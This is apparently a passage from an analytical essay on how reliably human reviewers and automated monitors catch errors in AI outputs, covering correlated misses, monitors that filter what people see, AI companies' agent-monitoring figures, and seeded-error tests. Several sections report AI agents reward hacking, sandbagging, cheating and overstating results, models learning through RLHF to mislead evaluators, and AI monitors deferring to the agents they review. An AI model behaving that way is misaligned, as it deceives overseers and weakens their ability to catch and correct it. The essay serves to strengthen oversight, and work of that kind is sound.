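An operator who can't get one reviewer's miss rate low enough may add a second, as Article 14 requires for biometric matches. If each reviewer missed 30 percent of errors and their misses were independent, only 9 percent of errors would get past both. In the example of 10,000 outputs with ten errors, that would cut the expected escapes from 3 to 0.9 and raise the chance of no escape from 5 to 41 percent.

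Multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates works only if the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. But the errors the first reviewer misses are usually harder than average. Suppose each reviewer misses 5 percent of the easier half of errors and 55 percent of the harder half, which is still 30 percent overall. Both reviewers miss 0.25 percent of the easier errors and about 30 percent of the harder ones, so about 15 percent of all errors get past both. The chance that no error escapes in 10,000 outputs is then 22 percent, instead of the 41 percent that multiplying gives. This happens even if the reviewers never speak to each other.

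Further reviewers make the multiplied figure even more misleading:

| Reviewers | Errors all of them miss, by multiplying | Errors all of them miss, with easy and hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.5% |

The argument comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and running them side by side. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that such versions would fail together more often than multiplication predicts if some inputs are harder than others, even when the teams work independently. For reviewers, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular error. Then

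P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, this is 0.09 + 0.0625, or about 15 percent. A variance is never negative, so two reviewers drawn from the same pool can't do better than multiplication predicts.

Reviewers of different kinds can. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions written by different methods, where the variance becomes a covariance:

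P(both miss) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative if reviewer B tends to catch the errors that reviewer A tends to miss. If A misses 5 percent of one half of the errors and 55 percent of the other, and B does the reverse, less than 3 percent of all errors get past both reviewers. A lawyer and an accountant checking the same contract might come close to this, but two lawyers with the same training and checklist probably would not.

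### How much credit a checker deserves

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants need a figure for the chance that a checker overlooks a worker's mistake. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the industry sets out a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). The analyst judges how closely the checker's performance depends on the worker's, considering for instance whether they work at the same time and place, and picks one of five levels. If the checker would fail with probability N when working independently, the handbook gives a formula for the probability that they fail once the worker has. The same formulas can describe two reviewers who each miss 30 percent:

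| Dependence | Chance the second fails if the first has | With N at 30% | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 30% | 9% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 34% | 10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 40% | 12% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 65% | 20% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

At high dependence, even an excellent checker, with N at 1 percent, overlooks just over half of the errors that the first person missed. Swain and Guttmann set these levels largely by judgement, and they had plant operators in mind, not people reading AI output. The formulas are therefore better for testing how quickly a guarantee weakens than for predicting a miss rate.

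Dependence between reviewers also affects whether a second one is worth the extra false alarms. Suppose two reviewers have a d′ of 2 and neutral thresholds, and either can reject an output. If they are independent, together they miss 2.5 percent of errors and reject 29 percent of sound outputs. A single reviewer who lowered their threshold enough to reject 29 percent of sound outputs would miss 7 percent of errors, so the second reviewer is a real improvement. If the reviewers are highly dependent, together they miss 9 percent of errors. If their false alarms overlap to the same degree, they reject about 22 percent of sound outputs. A single reviewer at that rate would miss 11 percent of errors, so the operator would be paying a second salary to reduce misses by less than two percentage points.

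### Checking less because someone else is checking

Reviewers may work less hard when they share a task than they would alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment, people who monitored an automated system with a crewmate cross-checked it significantly less often than people who monitored it alone. Even together, the two crewmates did not make significantly more checks than one person working alone.

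A robot partner may have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) had people inspect pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. The participants were 42 German students, according to a British Psychological Society summary. Some worked alone, while others saw boards that a robot had already checked. Late in the session, the robot failed to mark five defects. People paired with it found 3.3 of the five on average, a miss rate of 34 percent, while people working alone found 4.2, a miss rate of 16 percent.

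The people paired with the robot still inspected almost all of each board and took their time. They seem to have looked less attentively, so a log of what they opened and for how long would not have revealed the problem.

The robot had also been very reliable up to then, so the participants may have trusted it too much, as in the experiments on complacency, rather than cared less because the task was shared. The study can't separate the two explanations. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers said the main limitation was the laboratory setting, where people know they are being watched. Participants also saw only the robot's results and did not work directly with it. Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers, expects motivation to fall much more in longer shifts with little feedback, but the experiment lasted only about 90 minutes and did not test this.

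A loss of effort on this scale can cancel the benefit of adding a weak partner. If the person's miss rate rises from 16 to 34 percent and the partner misses a share *a* of defects, 0.34 × *a* get past both. This is below 16 percent only if *a* is below 47 percent. With a partner that misses 60 percent, about 20 percent of defects would escape, more than if the person had worked alone. Two people from the same pool who both slackened to 34 percent would let at least 12 percent through, whereas multiplying the 16 percent miss rates of two people who work alone gives 2.6 percent.

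### A monitor that decides what the person sees

An automated monitor often works as a filter, reading everything and passing only the cases it flags to a person. The person can then catch only the errors that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 80 percent of errors and the person catches 70 percent of those, together they catch 56 percent. Of every 100 errors, 20 never reach the person and the person misses another 24.

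If the same monitor and person both checked every output and either could block it, they would catch 94 percent of errors, assuming their misses are independent. An operator who says a system has "an automated monitor and human review" could mean either arrangement, so the share of errors that escapes could be 6 percent or 44 percent.

In the filter arrangement, adding the person lowers the catch rate, because a monitor that blocked everything it flagged would stop 80 percent of errors. The person's job is to release sound outputs that the monitor flagged by mistake. That may be essential, because few organisations could tolerate a monitor that blocked so much good work, but it adds no protection against the errors the monitor misses.

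Filtering outputs through a monitor makes the person's job easier. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and the monitor flags 80 of them along with 5 percent of the sound ones. The person reviews 575 outputs instead of 10,000, and 14 percent of them are faulty instead of 1 percent. Both changes should help, since reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect) and when they have more to review. But the monitor has already missed 20 faulty outputs, so to match a reviewer who reads everything and catches 70 percent of errors, the person has to catch 70 of the 80 faulty outputs that were flagged, or 87.5 percent.

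When the monitor and the person tend to miss the same errors, they catch fewer in total if both check everything, but more if the person sees only what the monitor flags. Suppose half of the errors are hard. The person catches 95 percent of easy errors and 45 percent of hard ones, and the monitor flags all the easy errors and 60 percent of the hard ones, so their average rates are 70 and 80 percent. If both check everything, they catch 89 percent of errors, compared with 94 percent if their misses were independent, because the hard errors tend to escape both. If the monitor acts as a filter, they catch 61 percent instead of 56, because the errors that reach the person are easier than average. An operator who has both check everything should therefore choose a monitor that tends to miss different errors than the person does. But a monitor that detects errors people can't recognise is of little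 use as a filter unless it also explains what it found.

### What AI companies report

AI companies use filters on a very large scale to monitor the agents that do the companies' research and engineering. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures. Those for Anthropic come from the company's August 2026 risk report and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), which presents oversight of agents as one of three things the public should be able to track.

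On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week. That is one or two in every thousand, so the total must be about 50 to 100 million a week. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50 of them. People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most one in a million of all transcripts on the platform.

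Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the coding sessions run by OpenAI's agents went to human reviewers. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months, and about 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity. Many of those alerts came from the company's own tests, and no real session triggered an alert at the highest level.

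One person working 40 hours a week could spend 48 minutes on each of the fifty weekly transcripts, although some are extremely long. Tiredness and haste may therefore matter less here than for a developer facing hundreds of prompts, but reviewers can't catch harmful transcripts that never reach them. If the monitors flag 80 percent of harmful transcripts, the automated filtering keeps half of those, and the reviewers recognise 95 percent of the harmful transcripts they read, the whole process catches 38 percent. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 40 percent, while perfect filtering would raise it to 76 percent.

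Nobody outside the companies can replace these invented rates with real ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI monitors, know of no published test of the human reviewers behind the monitors. They propose that companies run one with planted flaws.

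OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence that the monitor catches what people notice. But employees probably report the more obvious cases, and a problem that both they and the monitor missed would not appear in the comparison.

Most of this review also happens after the agent has acted. At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Such review can lead to a fix before a problem recurs, but it can't support a guarantee against irreversible harm. A burst of flags would lengthen the delay. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 transcripts a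 week, though they accept that a company could speed up in an emergency.

### Catch rates depend on the false-alarm rate

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well language models can monitor AI agents. The models audited records of agents' work that people had labelled for misbehaviour at the request of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless records, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80 percent of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

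These rates don't carry over to a monitor that has to flag far fewer transcripts. At 50 million transcripts a week, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would mean 2.5 million false alarms, and Anthropic's monitors flag at most 0.2 percent of transcripts. Under the standard signal detection model, an auditor that catches 80 percent of cases at a 5 percent false-alarm rate (a d′ of about 2.5) would catch only about 35 percent at a 0.2 percent rate. Anthropic's monitors may be better at telling misbehaviour from harmless transcripts, so this is not an estimate of their performance. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not suitable for catching nearly every case.

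People's labels also define which records count as misbehaviour. If a human labeller and an AI auditor both overlooked a clever piece of cheating, the test would record a correct rejection and not a miss. High agreement with the labels therefore leaves open how many errors the two miss together. (The sandbagging cases are less affected, because researchers typically produced them by instructing a model to underperform.)

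### Whether people and AI miss different errors

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that an imperfect AI system can still make a laboratory much safer as an extra check. The paper responds to a test in which no AI model identified more than 70 percent of laboratory hazards. Radpour calculates that if a researcher notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI system notices 70 percent, only 6 percent escape both. If the researcher is tired and notices only half, 15 percent escape both.

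These combined miss rates are the products of the two individual rates (20% × 30% and 50% × 30%), so the calculation assumes independence and can't be evidence for it. Radpour says that an AI adviser's errors remain "largely uncorrelated with human attentional failures" but does not measure the correlation. The paper cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. The drop is good evidence that the combination helped, but it could come from a weak system with independent errors or a strong one whose errors overlap with the doctors'.

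Shi and colleagues' published results allow a direct check for a different kind of task. Of every 1,000 questions, groups of people without help got 375 wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, got 347 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 130, but both were wrong on 220. These people had not seen any advice from Sonnet, so deference can't explain the overlap. Some questions were presumably harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

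Radpour has a stronger case for lapses of attention. A tired person who stops concentrating may miss easy and hard hazards alike, and nothing makes an AI system lapse at the same moments. Suppose a rested researcher misses 20 percent of hazards, the AI system misses 30 percent, and the system also misses half of the hazards the researcher misses. Then 10 percent escape both, well above the 6 percent Radpour gets by multiplying the two rates. If fatigue adds lapses at random until the researcher misses half of all hazards, 17.5 percent escape both, fairly close to Radpour's 15 percent. Multiplication therefore predicts a monitor's benefit better when the reviewer is inattentive than when an attentive reviewer doesn't recognise the fault.

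The overlap grows if the person relies on the AI system's judgement, as Radpour acknowledges. Groups that had Sonnet's help, for example, corrected fewer of its errors than groups without it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. That figure includes people who would have chosen the option anyway, so it overstates the agents' influence.

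AI monitors can also defer to the agents they review. When METR used language models to investigate a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, it found that one of the investigating models, GPT-5.6 Sol, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Using a monitor from a different company might reduce its overlap with the agent, but Hall and Thompson had only begun to study whether models fairly judge other models from their own company.

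### A combination that found more cancers

A Swedish trial of breast screening shows that people and AI together can do better than two people. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

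Screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other group, and false alarms were no more common in the AI group. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. In interim results, radiologists also did 44 percent less reading for the AI group.

The reduction in misses is less certain than those percentages suggest. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the usual group had 100 cancers, 74 found at screening and 26 found later, the published percentages imply about 95 found at screening and 23 found later in an AI group with the same number of people. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would have caused harm in later years, but others might never have done so. Some of the cancers found later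 may also have been invisible on the scan, in which case the reader did not miss them.

The software could not remove a scan from human review, so radiologists still reviewed every scan, whereas a monitor that passes on only flagged cases would reduce that coverage. The software directed the radiologists' effort towards the scans most likely to show cancer. The trial also measured what the software and radiologists missed as a combined system, so its result does not depend on assumptions about how much their misses overlap.

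## Measuring the miss rate with seeded errors

Breast screening programmes can count some of the cancers their readers miss, because a missed cancer may cause symptoms before the next appointment. Few operators of AI systems have a similar way to count missed errors. When a reviewer approves a faulty output, the log shows the same approval as it would for a sound one.

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 outputs and reject 7 that really are faulty. The number of errors they catch is *N* × *p* × (1 − *m*), where *N* is the number of outputs, *p* is the share that are faulty, and *m* is the miss rate. The operator knows only *N* and the result. Ten errors and a miss rate of 30 percent would give 7, but so would 70 errors and a miss rate of 90 percent. With few false alarms, the approval rate would be about 99.9 percent either way. If later complaints reveal three more errors, reviewers missed at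 least 3 of 10, but the true miss rate could be much higher because many errors do no visible harm.

To measure *m*, the operator needs seeded errors, which are known faults that it hides among real outputs to see whether the reviewer catches them. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the principle predates airport security screening, citing a 1964 text by the psychologist Donald Broadbent on radar monitoring and industrial inspection. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test of approval prompts was also a seeded error, although each tester saw only one.

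### Running the test

The operator starts by defining the kinds of error to test, since reviewers may catch nearly all errors of one kind and hardly any of another. Lijo, for example, seeded financial briefs with five kinds of wrong figure: a figure from an earlier period, a year-to-date total, another company's figure, a figure with transposed digits, and a margin calculated from the wrong numerator. Each error was easy to score because the right figure was in the company's published accounts.

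The classes of seeded errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all passages deleted from the papers. People may not share this weakness, but a test containing only wrong statements could not show whether they do.

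The next step is to build realistic cases. Past failures of the same AI system are good material, but the operator knows mostly about the ones that reviewers caught, which are probably easier to catch than average. Failures that got past review and surfaced later make better seeds. Someone other than the person who wrote a seed should confirm that it is wrong. In the experiment on scores for teaching videos, the researchers had to discard 8 of their 34 planted errors.

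The operator then inserts the seeds unannounced and at a low rate, spread over reviewers and times of day. Reviewers may know that testing takes place, but not which outputs are seeds. The operator must also ensure that a missed seed does no harm, for instance by blocking seeded commands from running. The original output still needs a proper review afterwards.

Every seed is an error that reviewers either catch or miss, so seeds can't show how often reviewers object to sound work. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system that caught 71 errors may also have raised many groundless objections. Human reviewers' rejections are on record, so the operator can have someone check all of them, or a random sample, for false alarms. It can also insert outputs it knows to be sound and count how many are rejected.

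Finally, the operator reports the results by class of error and by time on shift. Airport data show that results can be broken down by time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of seeded X-ray images in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes under a high workload.

### How many seeded errors are enough

A reviewer with a miss rate of *m* catches all of *n* independent seeds with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If a reviewer has caught them all, the 95 percent upper limit on *m* is the value that makes this probability 5 percent:

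*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If overseers miss none of 60 seeded errors, the operator can say with 95 percent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. To show that it is below 0.5 percent, the operator needs about 600 seeded errors with no misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 0.5 percent is the miss rate needed for a 95 percent chance that no error escapes.

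| Seeded errors | Upper limit on *m* with no misses | Upper limit with one miss | Outputs needed at one seed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 6,000 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 30,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 60,000 |

Even good reviewers will often fail such a test. Someone with a true miss rate of 0.25 percent, half the limit, would miss at least one of 600 seeds 78 percent of the time. An operator might be tempted to repeat the test until the reviewer catches every seed, and report only that result. A reviewer who misses 5 percent of errors has a 38 percent chance of at least one perfect score in ten tests of 60 seeds each. The operator should therefore fix the number of seeds in advance and report every test.

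The figures in the table apply to one class of error under one set of conditions. Showing a miss rate below 0.5 percent for each of four classes would take 2,400 seeds, or 240,000 outputs at one seed per 100. The seeds must also differ, because 600 copies of the same fault test little more than whether reviewers recognise that fault.

Detecting a large miss rate takes far fewer seeded errors than detecting a small one. If reviewers miss 12 of 60, the estimated miss rate is 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 32 percent. That is imprecise, but enough to refute a claim that reviewers catch 95 percent of errors.

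Seeds can also help estimate how many real errors there were. If reviewers caught 45 of 60 seeds, their catch rate on seeds was 75%. If they also caught 9 real errors, and real errors were as hard to catch as seeds, there were about 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 real errors, of which reviewers missed about 3.

### Estimating misses from two reviewers' overlap

Capture–recapture can estimate the number of errors without seeding any. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. For AI outputs, two reviewers check the same work separately. The errors the first reviewer finds correspond to the marked fish, and the errors the second finds correspond to the second catch.

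If reviewer A finds *a* errors, reviewer B finds *b*, and *k* of them are the same, then A found a share *k*/*b* of B's errors. If A is equally good at finding all the others, the total number of errors is

*a* × *b* / *k*

Suppose A finds 30 errors, B finds 28, and they have 21 in common. The estimated total is 40. Together they found 37, so about 3 remain unseen. A's estimated miss rate is 25 percent and B's is 30 percent.

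The method assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. The earlier pair of reviewers each miss 5 percent of the easier half of errors and 55 percent of the harder half. Out of 100 errors, each finds 70, and about 55 of these are the same because both reviewers find mostly easy errors. The formula gives a total of 89 errors instead of 100, and a miss rate of 21 percent instead of 30. The reviewers found about 85 different errors between them, so the operator would expect about 4 unseen errors when there are 15.

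Reviewers who talk to each other or follow the same checklist can find too many of the same errors, which makes the estimate of missed errors too low. If the reviewers have complementary skills, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high. An error that neither reviewer could recognise does not affect the overlap. Litvak knew about the seven deleted passages only because he had deleted them himself.

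Errors may also be too rare for a stable estimate. If two reviewers each find 7 errors in 10,000 outputs, the estimated total is 9.8 when they have five errors in common and 12.3 when they have four. Still, capture–recapture uses real errors, so it avoids unrealistic seeds. An operator who already pays for two reviewers can calculate the estimate at little extra cost. If both reviewers have similar training, the estimate is probably a minimum.

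### Weapons that exist only on the screen

Airports have tested people with seeded errors on a far larger scale than any AI company has. Threat image projection inserts pictures of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), screeners see a message if they detect the inserted item, if they fail to report it in time, or if they raise an alarm when the system has inserted nothing.

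In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million threat image tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system projected a threat image into 2.9 percent of bags. The data contain no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

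Buser and colleagues asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences and not chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. By the formula, 200 images would give 0.82 and 400 would give 0.90. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. A reviewer of AI outputs who saw two seeded errors a week would need about two years to reach 0.8, by which time the AI system would probably have changed.

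As scores rose, it became harder to tell screeners apart. By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images. Screeners may have become better at detecting weapons, or they may have begun to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They suggest replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 percent.

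The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners missed 21 percent of the items in 1,184 of these covert tests, a higher miss rate than for projected images. Screeners with better projection scores also did better in the covert tests, so the scores helped identify the better screeners, but they overstated how well screeners detected real items. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who detects 90 percent of projected items to detect 90 percent of real ones.

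The published model implies that a screener with an average projection score, working at one checkpoint with one type of machine, would miss about 18 percent of guns in the easiest covert tests and 65 percent in the hardest. Hindsight may exaggerate this gap, because the airport's staff reassessed each test's difficulty after learning the result.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, American rules similarly require clinical laboratories to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. Even without knowing the right result, a laboratory that knows which sample is the test can take extra care with it, so its score may not reflect its routine work.

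### Why the measured rate is often too low

Reviewers of AI outputs may also be more careful when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate detection for this reason. Keeping the seeds unannounced helps only if reviewers can't recognise them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), cited by Buser and colleagues, reports that screeners thought about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. If reviewers recognise a third of the seeds and catch all of those, but miss 30 percent of the rest, the measured miss rate is 20 percent. An operator can check whether seeds are recognisable by showing people a mix of seeds and real errors and asking which are which.

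Feedback can also cause misses. A screener who flags a bag and learns that the system projected nothing may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A developer who refuses a suspicious command and learns that it was not a test could make the same mistake and approve it. The operator could avoid this by giving feedback later, or by requiring a second look at every rejected output that was not a seeded error.

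Seeds that are easier to catch than real errors are a more basic problem, and the covert tests suggest that this problem persists even after decades of development. An operator should compare its seeds with the real errors that reviewers missed and that were discovered later, and replace the seeds if reviewers catch a much larger share of them than of comparable real errors. Seeds could also be harder to catch than real errors, which would make reviewers look worse than they are.

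Seeding also raises the base rate of errors. If one output in 1,000 contains a real error and the operator adds seeds to 3 percent of outputs, reviewers encounter errors about 30 times as often as before. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect, so they should miss a smaller share of errors. Suppose they miss 10 percent of seeds in a month-long trial and their criterion, c, rises by 0.3 when it ends. Their miss rate would rise to 16 percent, even though that shift is only about half the smallest one calculated earlier for searches for weapons, tools and cancer.

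This bias matters less if the seeding never stops. Real errors then arrive in the same stream as seeded ones, so reviewers review both with the same expectations. (Airports use projected images partly to keep screeners alert in this way.) But the measured rate applies only while the seeding continues, and reviewers may learn to look for the kinds of error the operator seeds and overlook others.

### Testing the people behind AI monitors

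AI companies already use seeded errors, mostly to test monitoring software. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how OpenAI and Anthropic construct transcripts of harmful behaviour, called synthetic attacks, and check whether their automated monitors flag them. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. Apollo Research has also seeded failures into real agents' transcripts to test automated reviewers at both companies.

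Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo proposed in November 2026 that companies extend the test to the whole process. A company would place flaws, such as a code change that gives attackers hidden access, across all of its agents' activity and count the share that neither monitors nor people identify. They call this measure end-to-end detection efficacy. They want a US standards body to develop a reporting standard that includes it, and they want independent assessors to check what companies report.

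In the notation of the escape formula, their measure is 1 − *q*(1 − *m*), where *q* is the share of flaws that reach a person. An oversight guarantee should be based on this figure because it includes both the flaws that people never see and the ones they see but miss. But it doesn't show which stage failed. If 62 percent of seeds escape, reviewers might have seen 40 percent of the seeds and caught 95 percent of those, or seen all of them and caught 38 percent. GovAI recommends that companies report the stages separately, including the share of synthetic attacks that reach people and the share of those that people escalate. A company that logs where it lost each seed could publish both the overall figure and the figures for each stage from one test.

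Testing the human stage would be slow. People at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts a week from the company's main internal platform. If a tenth of those were seeds, reviewers would take 12 weeks to read 60 seeds and more than two years to read 600. If only 40 percent of seeds reach a person, the company would have to insert 150 at the start of the review process to test reviewers on 60. Adding seeds directly to the reviewers' queue would be quicker, but they should still pass through the AI system that summarises transcripts, since a poor summary could hide the flaw.

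Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the human reviewers behind these monitors, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists fixed sets of tests for models, monitoring and adversarial audits. Neither list includes a test of how often human reviewers miss a flaw.

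For the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, Pistillo and colleagues suggest a different test, in which a company has AI agents submit deliberately flawed proposals and reports how many of the proposals people override. This addresses the legitimate worry that executives will approve whatever the agents recommend, but decisions this consequential are rare. If a company seeded five flawed proposals in a year and people overrode all five, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that people miss fewer than 45 percent of flawed proposals. The test could expose routine rubber-stamping, but it couldn't support a strong guarantee.

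### Checklists and experiments

Regulators face the same choice between inspecting a process and measuring its results. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum (2025) expect tests of compliance with duties such as those in Article 14 of the EU AI Act to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments.

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has been told about the tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. This method is cheap and familiar, but an organisation could pass every check while its overseers miss most errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that a complete checklist may be impossible, since the details it could cover are endless, from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

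In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers detected faulty outputs, stepped in when necessary and corrected bad decisions accurately. Such an experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs people who know how to run it, and small firms may not have them. Results from one setting may not apply to another, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

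Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer. Anthropic's testers had a working way to refuse the dangerous command, which an auditor could have confirmed in minutes, yet most testers approved the command. A better combination might be a checklist that requires measurements, such as the number of seeded errors of each class in the past six months, how many of them reviewers missed, and how often reviewers rejected sound outputs. Continuous seeding would also answer part of the question about repetition, because it would produce new results after each update.

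Some duties would be hard to test with seeded errors. An operator can't seed an unfair loan refusal, for example, until it has chosen a definition of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. Measuring the miss rate against a target set in advance would make that argument harder to defend, at least for errors of fact.

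## Checking whether errors collect where people are weak

A seeded test measures how often reviewers miss the errors that the operator chose to plant. The system's real errors can come to differ from the planted ones, because developers train AI systems to produce work that people, or models standing in for people, approve of. Training penalizes the kinds of errors that reviewers notice, which makes them rarer, but it leaves unnoticed errors in place or even encourages them, because they earn as much reward as correct work. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

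Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors, 50 noticeable and 50 hidden. Reviewers miss 10 percent of the noticeable errors and 90 percent of the hidden ones. Training on the reviewers' approval then removes 45 of the noticeable errors but none of the hidden ones. In a worse case, 20 of the noticeable errors become hidden, because a system that can't solve a task is rewarded more for a plausible failure than for an obvious one.

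| | Before training | After training | After training, worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticeable errors | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden errors | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 45.5 | 63.5 |
| Average miss rate | 50% | 83% | 85% |

The reviewers are as good as before at catching each kind of error, yet their average miss rate has risen from 50 to 83 percent. The number of errors getting through has fallen by only 9 percent, and in the worse case it has risen by 27 percent. But the system looks five times better in the log, because reviewers now reject about a fifth as many faulty outputs. An operator who kept planting equal numbers of both kinds of error would still measure a miss rate of 50 percent.

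Developers can check by having experts re-examine a random sample of approved outputs, with far more time than the reviewers had. In a sample of 2,000, experts who caught everything would find about 10 errors before training and 9 after. If the system had really become five times better, they would find about 2. The developer should not train on the experts' verdicts, because training would then favour errors that the experts also miss.

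### Evidence that training has this effect

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early experiment with people, found that evaluators misjudged a model's answers and programs more often after the model was trained to gain human approval.

Some newer evidence comes from experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model learned to solve competition mathematics problems and a language model judged its solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The judge's rewards rose throughout training, but the share of correct solutions soon peaked and then fell. Their 2026 paper of the same name reports that the judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. The researchers could see this only because they had the right answers and used them for measurement, not for training.

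Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source. They did not test this on people, but they saw the effect every time they trained a single model directly on the judge's rewards. There is no obvious reason human judges would be exempt.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem with AI agents on difficult tasks. Runs in which the agent cheated and overstated its results achieved less but looked better to AI reviewers. The reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when they hadn't been told to look for it and what kind to expect. Such instructions help little if training shifts the errors towards kinds that nobody has described yet.

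### Research that looks sound to its reviewers

This selection matters a great deal for a widely discussed plan to make very capable AI safe. Under the plan, AI agents would do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help show that the next is safe, and people would review the work.

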